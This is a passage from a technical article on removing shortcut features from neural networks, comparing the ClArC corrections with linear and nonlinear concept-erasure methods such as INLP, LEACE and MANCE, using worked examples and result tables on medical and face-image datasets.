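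They looked for that evidence in heatmaps of unaltered photographs. At the late layer, the correction reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the moles. At a middle layer, it sometimes reduced the relevance of the moles too. These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover only a few example images and don't show whether the network would recognise a cancer beside a band-aid.

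The other experiments show how a CAV can include more than its target:

- In a network that predicts gender from faces, the shortcut was a shirt collar, which is more common in the photographs of men. After the shift and the projection, the average probability of "female" was 0.60, compared with 0.49 originally. Anders and colleagues suspect that the direction also included other features common among men with collars, such as uncovered ears. In photographs of women with collars, the correction did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance.
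- In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, some pictures of stoles have rounded corners. All of these pictures show the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples cannot separate the corners from the garment. Projection at a late layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, while the relevance of the corners rose.

The best layer also depended on the shortcut. The outline of a laptop lid was easier to remove at a middle layer, and mannequin heads at a late one.

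### Why it worked on hand X-rays and failed on skin photographs

Dreyer and colleagues ran a more demanding test by putting the shortcuts into the images themselves. They used pattern CAVs in three networks. Besides the brighter X-rays, hidden messages and timestamps described earlier, they tested a natural shortcut in CelebA, where people with visible collars rarely have blond hair. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after P-ClArC.

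| Network and test images | Bone Age, brightness | ISIC, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, clean | 78.8 → 78.9 | 76.2 → 75.1 | 68.7 → 68.3 | 93.7 → 56.6 |
| VGG16, biased | 49.8 → 77.4 | 34.9 → 49.0 | 43.5 → 62.6 | 82.8 → 60.8 |
| ResNet18, clean | 75.1 → 75.0 | 81.8 → 60.8 | 66.7 → 67.0 | 96.8 → 96.5 |
| ResNet18, biased | 46.3 → 70.7 | 56.8 → 59.9 | 52.9 → 61.7 | 58.3 → 64.4 |
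| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 78.2 → 65.2 | 84.2 → 19.7 | 73.9 → 74.1 | 96.6 → 96.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, biased | 44.3 → 35.1 | 62.9 → 29.6 | 53.2 → 54.6 | 58.3 → 55.0 |

On Bone Age with VGG16, P-ClArC recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the brightness shortcut, with no loss on clean images. On ISIC with EfficientNet-B0, it made the network much worse on both clean images and images containing a shortcut.

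These two cases differ in both the network and the dataset, and the rest of the table suggests that both matter. Removing the hidden message lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points for VGG16, but by 21 points for ResNet18 and 64.5 for EfficientNet-B0. Removing brightness lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by only 13 points. Every network lost substantial accuracy on at least one dataset. The collar correction did not harm EfficientNet-B0, but it reduced VGG16's accuracy to 56.6%, not much better than guessing between blond and not blond.

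Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss of clean accuracy because the shortcut may overlap with useful concepts in latent space. P-ClArC moves a clean image by the magnitude of hᵀ(a − m), so the loss depends on how widely clean images spread along h and how much the head uses that spread to tell classes apart. It doesn't depend on the strength of the shortcut. If clean images vary a lot along h, removing a faint shortcut reduces clean accuracy as much as removing a strong one.

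A faint shortcut is also harder to locate. Dreyer and colleagues brightened X-rays by mixing 30% white into every pixel, whereas the hidden message changed only the lowest two bits of each pixel value for EfficientNet-B0 and the lowest three for the other networks. If the message barely moves the activations, chance differences between the two sets of photographs make up a larger part of the CAV. The message was also rarer, appearing in 8% of the melanoma photographs for EfficientNet-B0, while the brightness shortcut was in 20% of the X-rays of its age group. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the figure was also 8% for VGG16, which lost little clean accuracy.

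The level to which P-ClArC moves the images may also have contributed. The brighter X-rays belonged to children aged 92 to 137 months, apparently the middle of the five age groups. Even if h partly follows age, the middle group's average is a reasonable compromise for the others. The hidden message, however, was in melanoma photographs. If h partly follows the difference between melanoma and other lesions, and m comes from clean melanomas, P-ClArC would make every lesion look more like a melanoma.

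These explanations remain guesses, because Dreyer and colleagues do not report how clean images of each class spread along h. Anyone who plans to use P-ClArC can measure this spread beforehand. Checking only the average accuracy afterwards can miss harm to particular classes. On ImageNet the average barely changed, but VGG16 became significantly worse at recognising classes related to timestamps, such as digital clocks and scoreboards.

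### When the head needs retraining

P-ClArC needs no retraining if the head already classifies images correctly when their activations are at the clean level along h. According to Delzer and Bender, it does in the original setting, where the shortcut occurs in only one class. The other classes contain only clean images, so the head had to learn to distinguish clean images from one another.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first activation, x, measures the shortcut and is 4 for images with a patch and 0 for all others. The second, y, measures a legitimate feature and is 1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones. In the training data, only some benign lesions have a patch. If the head computes y + x and predicts "benign" when the result is positive, it classifies every training image correctly. But a malignant lesion with a patch gets a score of 3, so the head predicts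 "benign" for it too. P-ClArC removes the shortcut direction by setting x to 0 for all images. The score is then y, and the prediction is correct.

Now suppose both classes contain the shortcut, but benign lesions usually have x = 4 and malignant ones usually have x = 0. The head might learn y + x − 2, which also classifies most training images correctly. Setting x to 0 changes the score to y − 2, which is negative for every lesion, so the corrected network classifies them all as malignant. Setting x to 2 would have avoided this. Otherwise, the head needs retraining, though here only its constant has to change.

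In Delzer and Bender's own experiments, every class contained examples with and without the shortcut. Some of their shortcuts, such as gender or the colour cast of a photograph, also have no natural clean version. For gender, they had to choose arbitrarily whether men or women were the clean examples, and m depends on that choice.

Retraining may also need to do more than adjust a constant. If the shortcut made training so easy that the head gave the legitimate feature little weight, removing the shortcut leaves a poor classifier, which P-ClArC alone cannot correct. Anders and colleagues therefore describe P-ClArC as suppressing a shortcut rather than unlearning it, and they see its main strength as giving a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the shortcut.

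Delzer and Bender recommend retraining only the layers after the projection. If the earlier layers also changed, the shortcut could end up in a different direction, and the fixed projection along the old h would no longer remove it. Even with the earlier layers frozen, the head can learn to rely more than before on the part of the shortcut that survives the projection, because that part still predicts the label in biased training data. Retraining is therefore safest on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

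## Erasing a subspace so that no linear classifier can recover the shortcut

A head retrained after a projection can learn to use whatever part of the shortcut the projection missed. Linear erasure is meant to prevent this for heads with a single linear layer. It edits the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the shortcut better than a constant guess, which is a stronger aim than removing one estimated direction. The method needs activations labelled for the shortcut, but not image pairs or access to the head.

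Papers usually call this "concept erasure", but researchers working on image generators use the same term for stopping a generator from producing certain content, such as pictures in a living artist's style. They judge success by the pictures, so a generator could pass their test while its activations still encoded the style. Linear erasure concerns only what a linear classifier can recover from the activations.

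### Iterative nullspace projection

The simplest approach is to train a probe for the shortcut, project out its weights, and repeat. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Null It Out* as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the shortcut from the current activations.
2. Replace all activations a with a − w(w · a)/(w · w), which removes everything along w.
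3. Train a new classifier on the result and continue until it does no better than always guessing the more common label.

After step 2, the old classifier gives every image the same score, but a classifier with different weights may still recover the shortcut. The weights from different rounds are perpendicular, so with a yes/no label, n rounds remove an n-dimensional subspace.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the difference between those two words' vectors, plus 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly, as expected for words chosen by their position along one direction. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

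INLP can need many rounds because it projects out filters instead of the shift that the shortcut causes. In the earlier two-neuron example, the shift is (1, 0), the noise correlation is 0.8 and half of the images contain the shortcut, so the filter is proportional to (1, −0.8). Projecting it out leaves a line along (0.8, 1), on which a new classifier is still right about 59% of the time, compared with 80% for the first. The second round has to delete that line too, which leaves nothing of either neuron, although the shortcut shifted only the first.

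In real networks, INLP can remove many more dimensions than needed. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a single projection to remove the difference between the two groups' means. For gender in word embeddings, this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. But INLP did better on a standard test of biased word associations.

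### Optimising the projection against the classifier

INLP deletes the weights of the classifier it has just trained, without checking whether removing another direction would do more to hinder the next one. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) optimise the projection for this purpose. Their objective is

min over w, max over P, of Σ ℓ(tᵢ, w · Pa(xᵢ)),

where ℓ is the classifier's loss, tᵢ is the shortcut label of image xᵢ, and P is an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The weights w make the loss as small as possible, and P makes it as large as possible. The user chooses k, ideally the smallest number at which the loss can rise no further.

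For squared error and centred data, the best P has an exact solution, which removes one direction, the covariance between the activations and the label. The classifier's average error then equals the variance of the label, the same as for the best constant guess. This covariance direction is the pattern CAV, whereas the first round of INLP removes the regression weights, which are the filter. Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary.

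For classification losses such as the logistic loss, they found no such formula. Optimising P directly is hard because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. For example, averaging the projections onto two perpendicular axes gives a matrix that halves every vector in their plane. R-LACE therefore allows P to be any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. It alternates between a gradient step on w that lowers the loss and one on P that raises it, then moves P back into the allowed set.

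### The exact condition for linear erasure

INLP and R-LACE both train classifiers in order to defeat them. Belrose and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary, because one can check linear erasure from the covariance alone. For a yes/no label t, their theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss.
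- Images with and without the shortcut have the same mean activations.
- Every neuron has zero covariance with t.

The second and third conditions are equivalent because the covariance is a multiple of the difference of means, as in the pattern CAV.

If the two groups have equal means, any linear score w · a + b has the same average in both. For a convex loss, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that average score. Giving every image the average score would therefore do at least as well as the classifier, so equal means rule out a useful linear classifier.

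For the other direction, suppose the best constant guess is optimal for the logistic loss. A small change in the weights then can't reduce the loss, so its derivative with respect to w must be zero at w = 0. If p is the fraction of images with the shortcut, the best constant guess assigns every image the probability p, which makes this derivative

E[(p − t)a] = −cov(a, t),

where E is the average over all images. If the covariance were not zero, a small step along it would give a better classifier.

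If an edit replaces a with Pa + b, for any matrix P and vector b, the covariance becomes P cov(a, t). By the theorem, the edit therefore erases the shortcut exactly when P maps the difference of means to zero. P-ClArC meets this condition if its direction is a pattern CAV computed from the same images, but generally not if it is a filter CAV.

A pattern CAV computed from pairs doesn't meet the condition either, unless the shortcut is the only average difference between the two sets in the real data. If images with band-aids also show different lesions, linear erasure has to remove that difference too.

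### The smallest edit that erases the shortcut

Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that sets all activations to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. Write h for the difference of means, m for the mean of all activations, and Σ for their covariance matrix. For a yes/no label, the edit is

a′ = a − h (w · (a − m)) / (w · h), where w = Σ⁻¹h.

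The weights w are the filter that linear regression would find, and h is the pattern. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much to remove, then removes that amount along the pattern. If Σ is not invertible, a pseudoinverse replaces Σ⁻¹.

One can derive this by asking what an edited neuron may contain. It has to be a weighted sum v · a, plus a constant, with zero covariance with the label, so v must be perpendicular to h. The closest such sum to the original neuron is its linear regression on all the allowed sums. What the regression leaves over is uncorrelated with each of them. A sum w · a has this property if v · Σw = 0 for every v perpendicular to h, which requires Σw to be a multiple of h, and so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹h. The remainder for neuron i is then w · (a − m) times the regression coefficient

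cov(aᵢ, w · a) / var(w · a) = hᵢ / (w · h).

Putting the neurons together gives the formula.

In the two-neuron example, the filter is (1, −0.8) and the pattern is (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts (a₁ − m₁) − 0.8(a₂ − m₂) from the first neuron and leaves the second unchanged. If clean images are centred on zero, then m = (0.5, 0). LEACE moves both an image at (1, 1) and its shortcut-shifted version at (2, 1) to (1.3, 1). Orthogonal projection along the mean difference would move both to (0.5, 1).

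Both edits erase the shortcut, but LEACE preserves more of the first neuron. The first neuron's noise is correlated with the second neuron, which contains no trace of the shortcut, so LEACE can use the second neuron to reconstruct part of that noise. The table compares the average squared distance that each edit moves the activations, with every projection centred on m.

| Edit | Mean squared change | Linear erasure? |
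|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | 0.37 | No |
| Two rounds of INLP | 2.25 | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection along the mean difference | 1.25 | Yes |
| LEACE | 0.61 | Yes |

Orthogonal projection removes the whole variance of the first neuron, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, with 1 from the noise and 0.25 from the shortcut. LEACE removes only the part that the second neuron cannot predict, which is 1.25 − 0.8² = 0.61.

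LEACE is a projection too, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is oblique rather than orthogonal. In the general formula,

a′ = a − W⁻¹QW(a − m), with W = Σ^(−1/2).

Multiplying by W whitens the activations, giving them equal variance in all directions. The orthogonal projection Q then isolates the directions correlated with the label, and W⁻¹ restores the original scale. A label with k categories has at most k − 1 such directions. To erase a part-of-speech label with 18 categories from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

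Like P-ClArC, LEACE makes any head exactly invariant along h, because moving a by ch adds the same ch to the part that LEACE subtracts. It also solves the problem that rescaling a neuron can change the effect of a correction. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix changes h and w so that the edited activations are multiplied by the same matrix. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their neurons therefore still make the same predictions after LEACE.

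Belrose and colleagues compared how well LEACE, R-LACE and INLP remove gender information from BERT's representations of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance while changing the representations little, although R-LACE came close.

In a larger test, Belrose and colleagues linearly erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's edit after editing the layers before it. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that also achieved linear erasure. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Language models use part-of-speech information to predict text, so some increase was inevitable, but much of the increase under orthogonal projection was avoidable.

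Oblique projections can make activations longer. In some layers, repeated editing made the activations grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one where necessary. The mixture still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that map h to zero also maps h to zero.

Erasure can also help diagnose a shortcut. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase combinations of concepts from an image classifier's activations, using LEACE and two other procedures. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when all the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests the classifier relied on the setting. This evidence depends on how cleanly each concept is erased,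 and removing one concept can also change the strength of others.

### What linear erasure leaves in the activations

The guarantee covers average loss but not accuracy. Suppose one activation is 1 for two thirds of the images with a shortcut and −2 for the rest, while it is −1 for two thirds of the clean images and 2 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of zero, so linear erasure holds. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 67% of the images correctly if the groups are equally large. Training with a convex loss would not find this threshold, because the larger errors on the other third of the images add more loss than the correct answers remove.

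The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using CelebA photographs, 85 pairs of attributes and four pretrained networks. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On photographs of new people, linear classifiers trained on the edited activations had average AUCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. The squared error in the estimated means grows with the ratio of neurons to images, so wide layers need many images.

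In the same experiment, nonlinear classifiers (small neural networks) recovered far more, with AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903. In the earlier example, with band-aid photographs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and clean ones at (0, 0), the two groups also have equal means, but a head with several layers can still detect the band-aid. Applying LEACE before such a head therefore doesn't stop it from using the shortcut.

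After erasure, a linear classifier can still recover the shortcut within a subset of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in *Null It Out* that gender might be unpredictable across all professions together but still predictable among nurses. To counter this, their refined version of INLP trains each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class.

He and colleagues show that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the shortcut is associated with the label and the activations still carry a linear signal for the task. They studied chest tubes, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). In a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. Classifiers can therefore learn to detect the tube instead of the disease.

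Suppose that after erasure, some linear score is still one point higher on average for images with pneumothorax, whether or not they show a tube. The disease then adds 0.88 points to the mean score of images with tubes and 0.11 points to the mean of the others. Linear erasure requires the two means to be equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, images with tubes must score 0.77 points lower on average. A classifier given the diagnosis can use this difference to detect the tube.

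He and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. They then trained classifiers to detect tubes from the edited activations and the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, the edit lowered the AUC of logistic regression from 0.822 to 0.606, but lowered the AUC of their strongest classifiers only from 0.870 to 0.771.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the mean difference between images with and without tubes separately for each diagnosis. It keeps the overall association between tubes and diagnosis, so a linear classifier can still predict the tube from the signs of disease. When they fitted and tested the edits on the same activations, logistic regression predicted the tube with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE had no advantage when they fitted the edits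 on separate data, probably because only about a hundred of the fitting images showed a tube without pneumothorax.

A head retrained after erasure can use information about the shortcut that remains in the activations. Belrose and colleagues took a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and measured the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The new classifier may have used differences between men and women within professions, which linear erasure across the whole dataset does not remove.

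### Erasing nonlinear information

One way to go further is to replace INLP's linear probe with a neural network. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) use the fact that a neural network behaves almost linearly near any one point, with its gradient in the role of the weights. If f(a) is the probe's log-odds that the concept is present, each step replaces a with

a − f(a)∇f(a)/‖∇f(a)‖².

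IGBP moves each point approximately onto a probe's decision boundary, then trains a new probe and repeats the process. For a linear probe with no constant term, each move is the same projection as in INLP.

Other methods compare the groups' whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns an orthogonal projection that makes these distributions similar. Its measure of similarity doesn't force the means to match, so the method combines the projection with a linear eraser. Obliviator (Akbari et al., 2025) maps the activations into a space of nonlinear features and removes the directions there that best predict the concept. If its output has a different number of dimensions from the original activations, the original head can't process it.

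Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted against one family of nonlinear classifiers have generalised poorly to others. They conjecture that no practical edit can protect against every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept like an encrypted message. Even complete erasure would not solve the chest-tube problem. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if activations are independent of the tube but still informative about the disease, they must reveal something about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

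MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, aims to limit the damage that nonlinear erasure causes. Its hypothesis is that edits which stay on the manifold of natural activations preserve other concepts better than equally effective edits which leave it. The method repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the current activations. MANCE retrains this probe every eight rounds.
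2. For each point a, compute the probe's gradient and scale it to a unit vector u.
3. Find the point's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and compute the main directions v₁, …, vᵣ in which they vary, with spreads σ₁, …, σᵣ.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions, giving more weight to those with a larger spread: d = Σ σⱼ(vⱼ · u)vⱼ. Scale d to a unit vector û.
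5. Replace a with a − λ(a · û)û, choosing λ so that the point moves by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

λ can be greater than 1, in which case the step carries the point past where its component along û is zero. The small step size keeps the flat approximation to the manifold reasonable, and the next round finds new neighbours around the new position.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalise the means, then projects out the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most. In the example with band-aids at (0, 2) and (0, −2), the projection would already remove the band-aid, because only the band-aid photographs vary along the second axis. MANCE++ then runs the 60 rounds on whatever remains.

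Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured leakage as how much more accurate a newly trained neural probe was than always guessing the most common label. They measured damage as the drop in accuracy on another concept, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows the average leakage in percentage points when damage had to stay below 1, 3 or 10 points. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 39 combinations of model and concept met the limit.

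| Method | Damage up to 1 point | Up to 3 points | Up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) |

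Allowing more damage hardly helps the linear methods, because the information they leave behind is nonlinear. MANCE++ has the lowest average leakage, but at the strictest limit that average excludes six combinations in which it fails to qualify. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it is closely related to profession. MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 3 of the 13 models with damage of up to 1 point, and in 12 with up to 5 points.

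Avitan and colleagues' comparison has weaknesses. For methods with many rounds, they apparently used test scores to pick the round with the least leakage, which gives these methods an advantage over LEACE. In another of their comparisons, Obliviator met the strictest limit in only 13 combinations, not 39. The version without the manifold constraint used the same λ for every point, so its poor results could be partly due to badly chosen step sizes. Zero leakage means only that one kind of small neural probe failed to find the concept.

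The same trade-off appeared in images. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 CelebA attributes and measured the damage to the five attributes most closely correlated with it. MANCE++ kept the damage within 1 point for 19 attributes, and brought the probe to chance for 15 of those. Obliviator kept the damage within 1 point for only two.

MANCE also needs more computation than LEACE. In a test with a small language model, fitting and applying it took about eight minutes on one GPU, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. To edit a new input, MANCE has to search the stored activations for neighbours, whereas LEACE applies one fixed formula. Avitan and colleagues evaluated the edits with newly trained probes, so their results don't show whether an existing classifier would stop relying on a shortcut when given the edited activations.

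## Training the later layers to ignore the direction

P-ClArC edits the activations but not the head. A head that relied heavily on the shortcut may classify poorly without it. The alternative is to train the head further until it stops responding to movement along h. The head can then learn to give more weight to legitimate features, and the network needs no extra layer at inference. This takes training data and some computing time, though Dreyer and colleagues needed only ten passes through the data.

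As with retraining after P-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one must not change, or the shortcut could move to a different direction. For example, the head with weights (4, −3, 1) ignores the band-aid direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the earlier layers were still training, they might learn to raise the third activation whenever a band-aid appears. The head would still ignore h, but band-aids would affect the score again. Training on biased data encourages this, because the band-aid still predicts the label. Dreyer and colleagues therefore freeze every layer up to and including the one where they computed the CAV. They suggest that one could later unfreeze these layers and continue training on clean data.

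### Adding the shortcut to the training activations

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut to the activations of images from every class, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* argues that adding a shortcut is easier than removing one. For example, an opaque watermark is easy to paste onto a clean image, but removing it does not recover the pixels underneath. Deleting every training image that contains the shortcut is another option, but this may also discard useful evidence.

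The formula is the one for P-ClArC with a different reference point:

a′ = a − h hᵀ(a − m₊),

where m₊ is the mean activations of examples with the shortcut. The edit applies only during training.

How much the head unlearns the shortcut depends on which examples receive it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* illustrates the method with a logistic regression trained on data where only class A contains the shortcut. After it adds the shortcut to some examples of class B and continues training, the decision boundary returns almost to where it would be without a shortcut. Both classes now contain examples with and without the shortcut, so a head that puts weight on the shortcut makes more mistakes.

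Dreyer and colleagues describe a version that moves all training examples to the shortcut's level. Nothing then varies along h during training, so the training data can't show that moving along h should leave the score unchanged. For the head with weights (1, 1, 1), the score rises by 1.4 for each unit along h. If clean photographs lie 3 units along h and photographs with band-aids lie 7, the edit raises the score of a clean photograph by 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, and training has to lower it again.

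Suppose training can change only the weight along h and the constant. Gradient descent changes the weight 7 times as much as the constant, because the activation along h is 7. If the constant falls by t, the score falls by 7 × 7t + t = 50t. Lowering the score by 5.6 therefore takes t = 0.112, and the weight falls by 0.784 to about 0.62. A real band-aid still raises the score by about 2.5, which is 44% of its original effect. The shortcut's effect shrinks only as a side effect of correcting the head's average score.

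### Penalising the head's response

Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) targets the response directly. It adds a penalty to the classification loss,

λ(∇g(a) · h)²,

where the gradient ∇g(a) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Its dot product with h is the slope of the output along h. For a linear head, this slope is w · h for every image, so the weights (1, 1, 1) give a penalty of 1.96λ and the weights (4, −3, 1) give zero.

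A classifier with K classes has K scores and one slope for each, d₁ to d_K. The square of their sum is a poor penalty because slopes with opposite signs cancel. If a band-aid raises the score for "benign" by 1 and lowers the score for "malignant" by 1, the sum is zero, but the prediction may change. The penalty would instead suppress a rise common to all classes, which is harmless because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

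Dreyer and colleagues found it better to give each class a random sign mᵢ, either 1 or −1, and draw new signs for every image. The penalty is then

(Σ mᵢdᵢ)² = Σ dᵢ² + Σ mᵢmⱼdᵢdⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different classes. The product mᵢmⱼ is equally often 1 and −1, so that sum averages to zero and the expected penalty is the sum of the squared slopes. Computing every slope separately would take 1,000 backward passes through the head for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but the random signs need only one.

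The strength λ needs tuning for each network. Dreyer and colleagues used validation data to choose it from values between 50 and 10¹². For brightness in the hand X-rays, they used 10⁸ in VGG16 and 5 × 10¹¹ in EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy falls again when λ exceeds its best value. They expect strong penalties to do harm when the CAV is inaccurate or overlaps with useful directions.

### Accuracy, remaining sensitivity and cost

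Dreyer and colleagues compared both methods with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older correction that penalises the output's gradient with respect to pixels instead of activations. RRR needs a mask marking the shortcut in each image. The table shows accuracy (clean/biased, in per cent) for the same shortcuts as in the P-ClArC tests.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | RRR | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
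|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Bone Age | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG16, ISIC | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| ResNet18, ISIC | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
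| ResNet18, ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
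| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC has the highest biased accuracy in every row, and it lowers clean accuracy by at most 5.5 points. The contrast with P-ClArC is clearest for the hidden message in ISIC with EfficientNet-B0, where P-ClArC left a clean accuracy of 19.7%. RR-ClArC used the same kind of pattern CAV and kept clean accuracy at 78.7%, while biased accuracy rose from 62.9% to 75.6%. The direction was evidently useful, so P-ClArC must have done much of its damage by changing the activations without letting the head adapt.

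RRR does well on CelebA, where the collar occupies a specific part of the image. It helps little with the brightness shortcut, and its gains on the hidden-message shortcut are smaller than those of the ClArC methods. These two shortcuts cover the whole image, so the mask does too, and the penalty applies to legitimate evidence as much as to the shortcut.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured the average size of the slope along h on biased images. In VGG16 and ResNet18 on Bone Age and ISIC, A-ClArC left 12–58% of the original slope, which fits the partial unlearning in the example above. RR-ClArC left 1–8%.

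A small slope does not guarantee that accuracy recovers. In VGG16 on ISIC, RR-ClArC reduced the slope by 97%, but accuracy was still 57.0% on biased images and 74.3% on clean ones. The hidden message must still have affected the output, perhaps because it also moved the activations in other directions.

A-ClArC takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning. RR-ClArC needs an extra backward pass through the head, which increased the training time of VGG16 by about 20%. RRR increased training time by about 73% for VGG16 and by 750% on average for EfficientNet-B0.

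### Ignoring the shortcut for one class only

In the ImageNet experiment, Dreyer and colleagues inserted timestamps into half of the training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They also put timestamps on 0.1% of the pictures from all classes and relabelled those as tench, which made the shortcut stronger. A timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a fish, but a network may need similar features to recognise a digital clock.

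RR-ClArC can restrict the penalty to the tench score by setting mᵢ to 1 for tench and 0 for every other class. To test whether this protects related classes, Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. These included digital clock, scoreboard, book jacket and menu. In VGG16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly reduced clean accuracy on these classes, while RRR and the class-specific RR-ClArC preserved it. With the penalty on all classes, RR-ClArC reduced accuracy about as much as the other two ClArC methods.

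In ResNet18, P-ClArC surprisingly improved accuracy on the related classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that P-ClArC raises the component along h in images where it is below average, which apparently made clocks and menus easier to recognise.

The class-specific penalty allows the timestamp to affect the scores of all the other classes. The network may no longer classify a photograph of a dog with a timestamp as a tench, but it could still classify it as a digital clock. Restricting the penalty to one class makes sense when the mistake to prevent concerns that class, such as classifying a cancer as benign.

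### Small slopes, large moves and noise

The RR-ClArC penalty measures the output's slope along the direction only at the training images. That is enough for a linear head, whose slope is the same everywhere, but a head with several layers can have zero slope at every training image and still change its output between them.

For example, let t be an image's position along h, and suppose the head adds

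6 / (1 + exp(−10(t − 5)))

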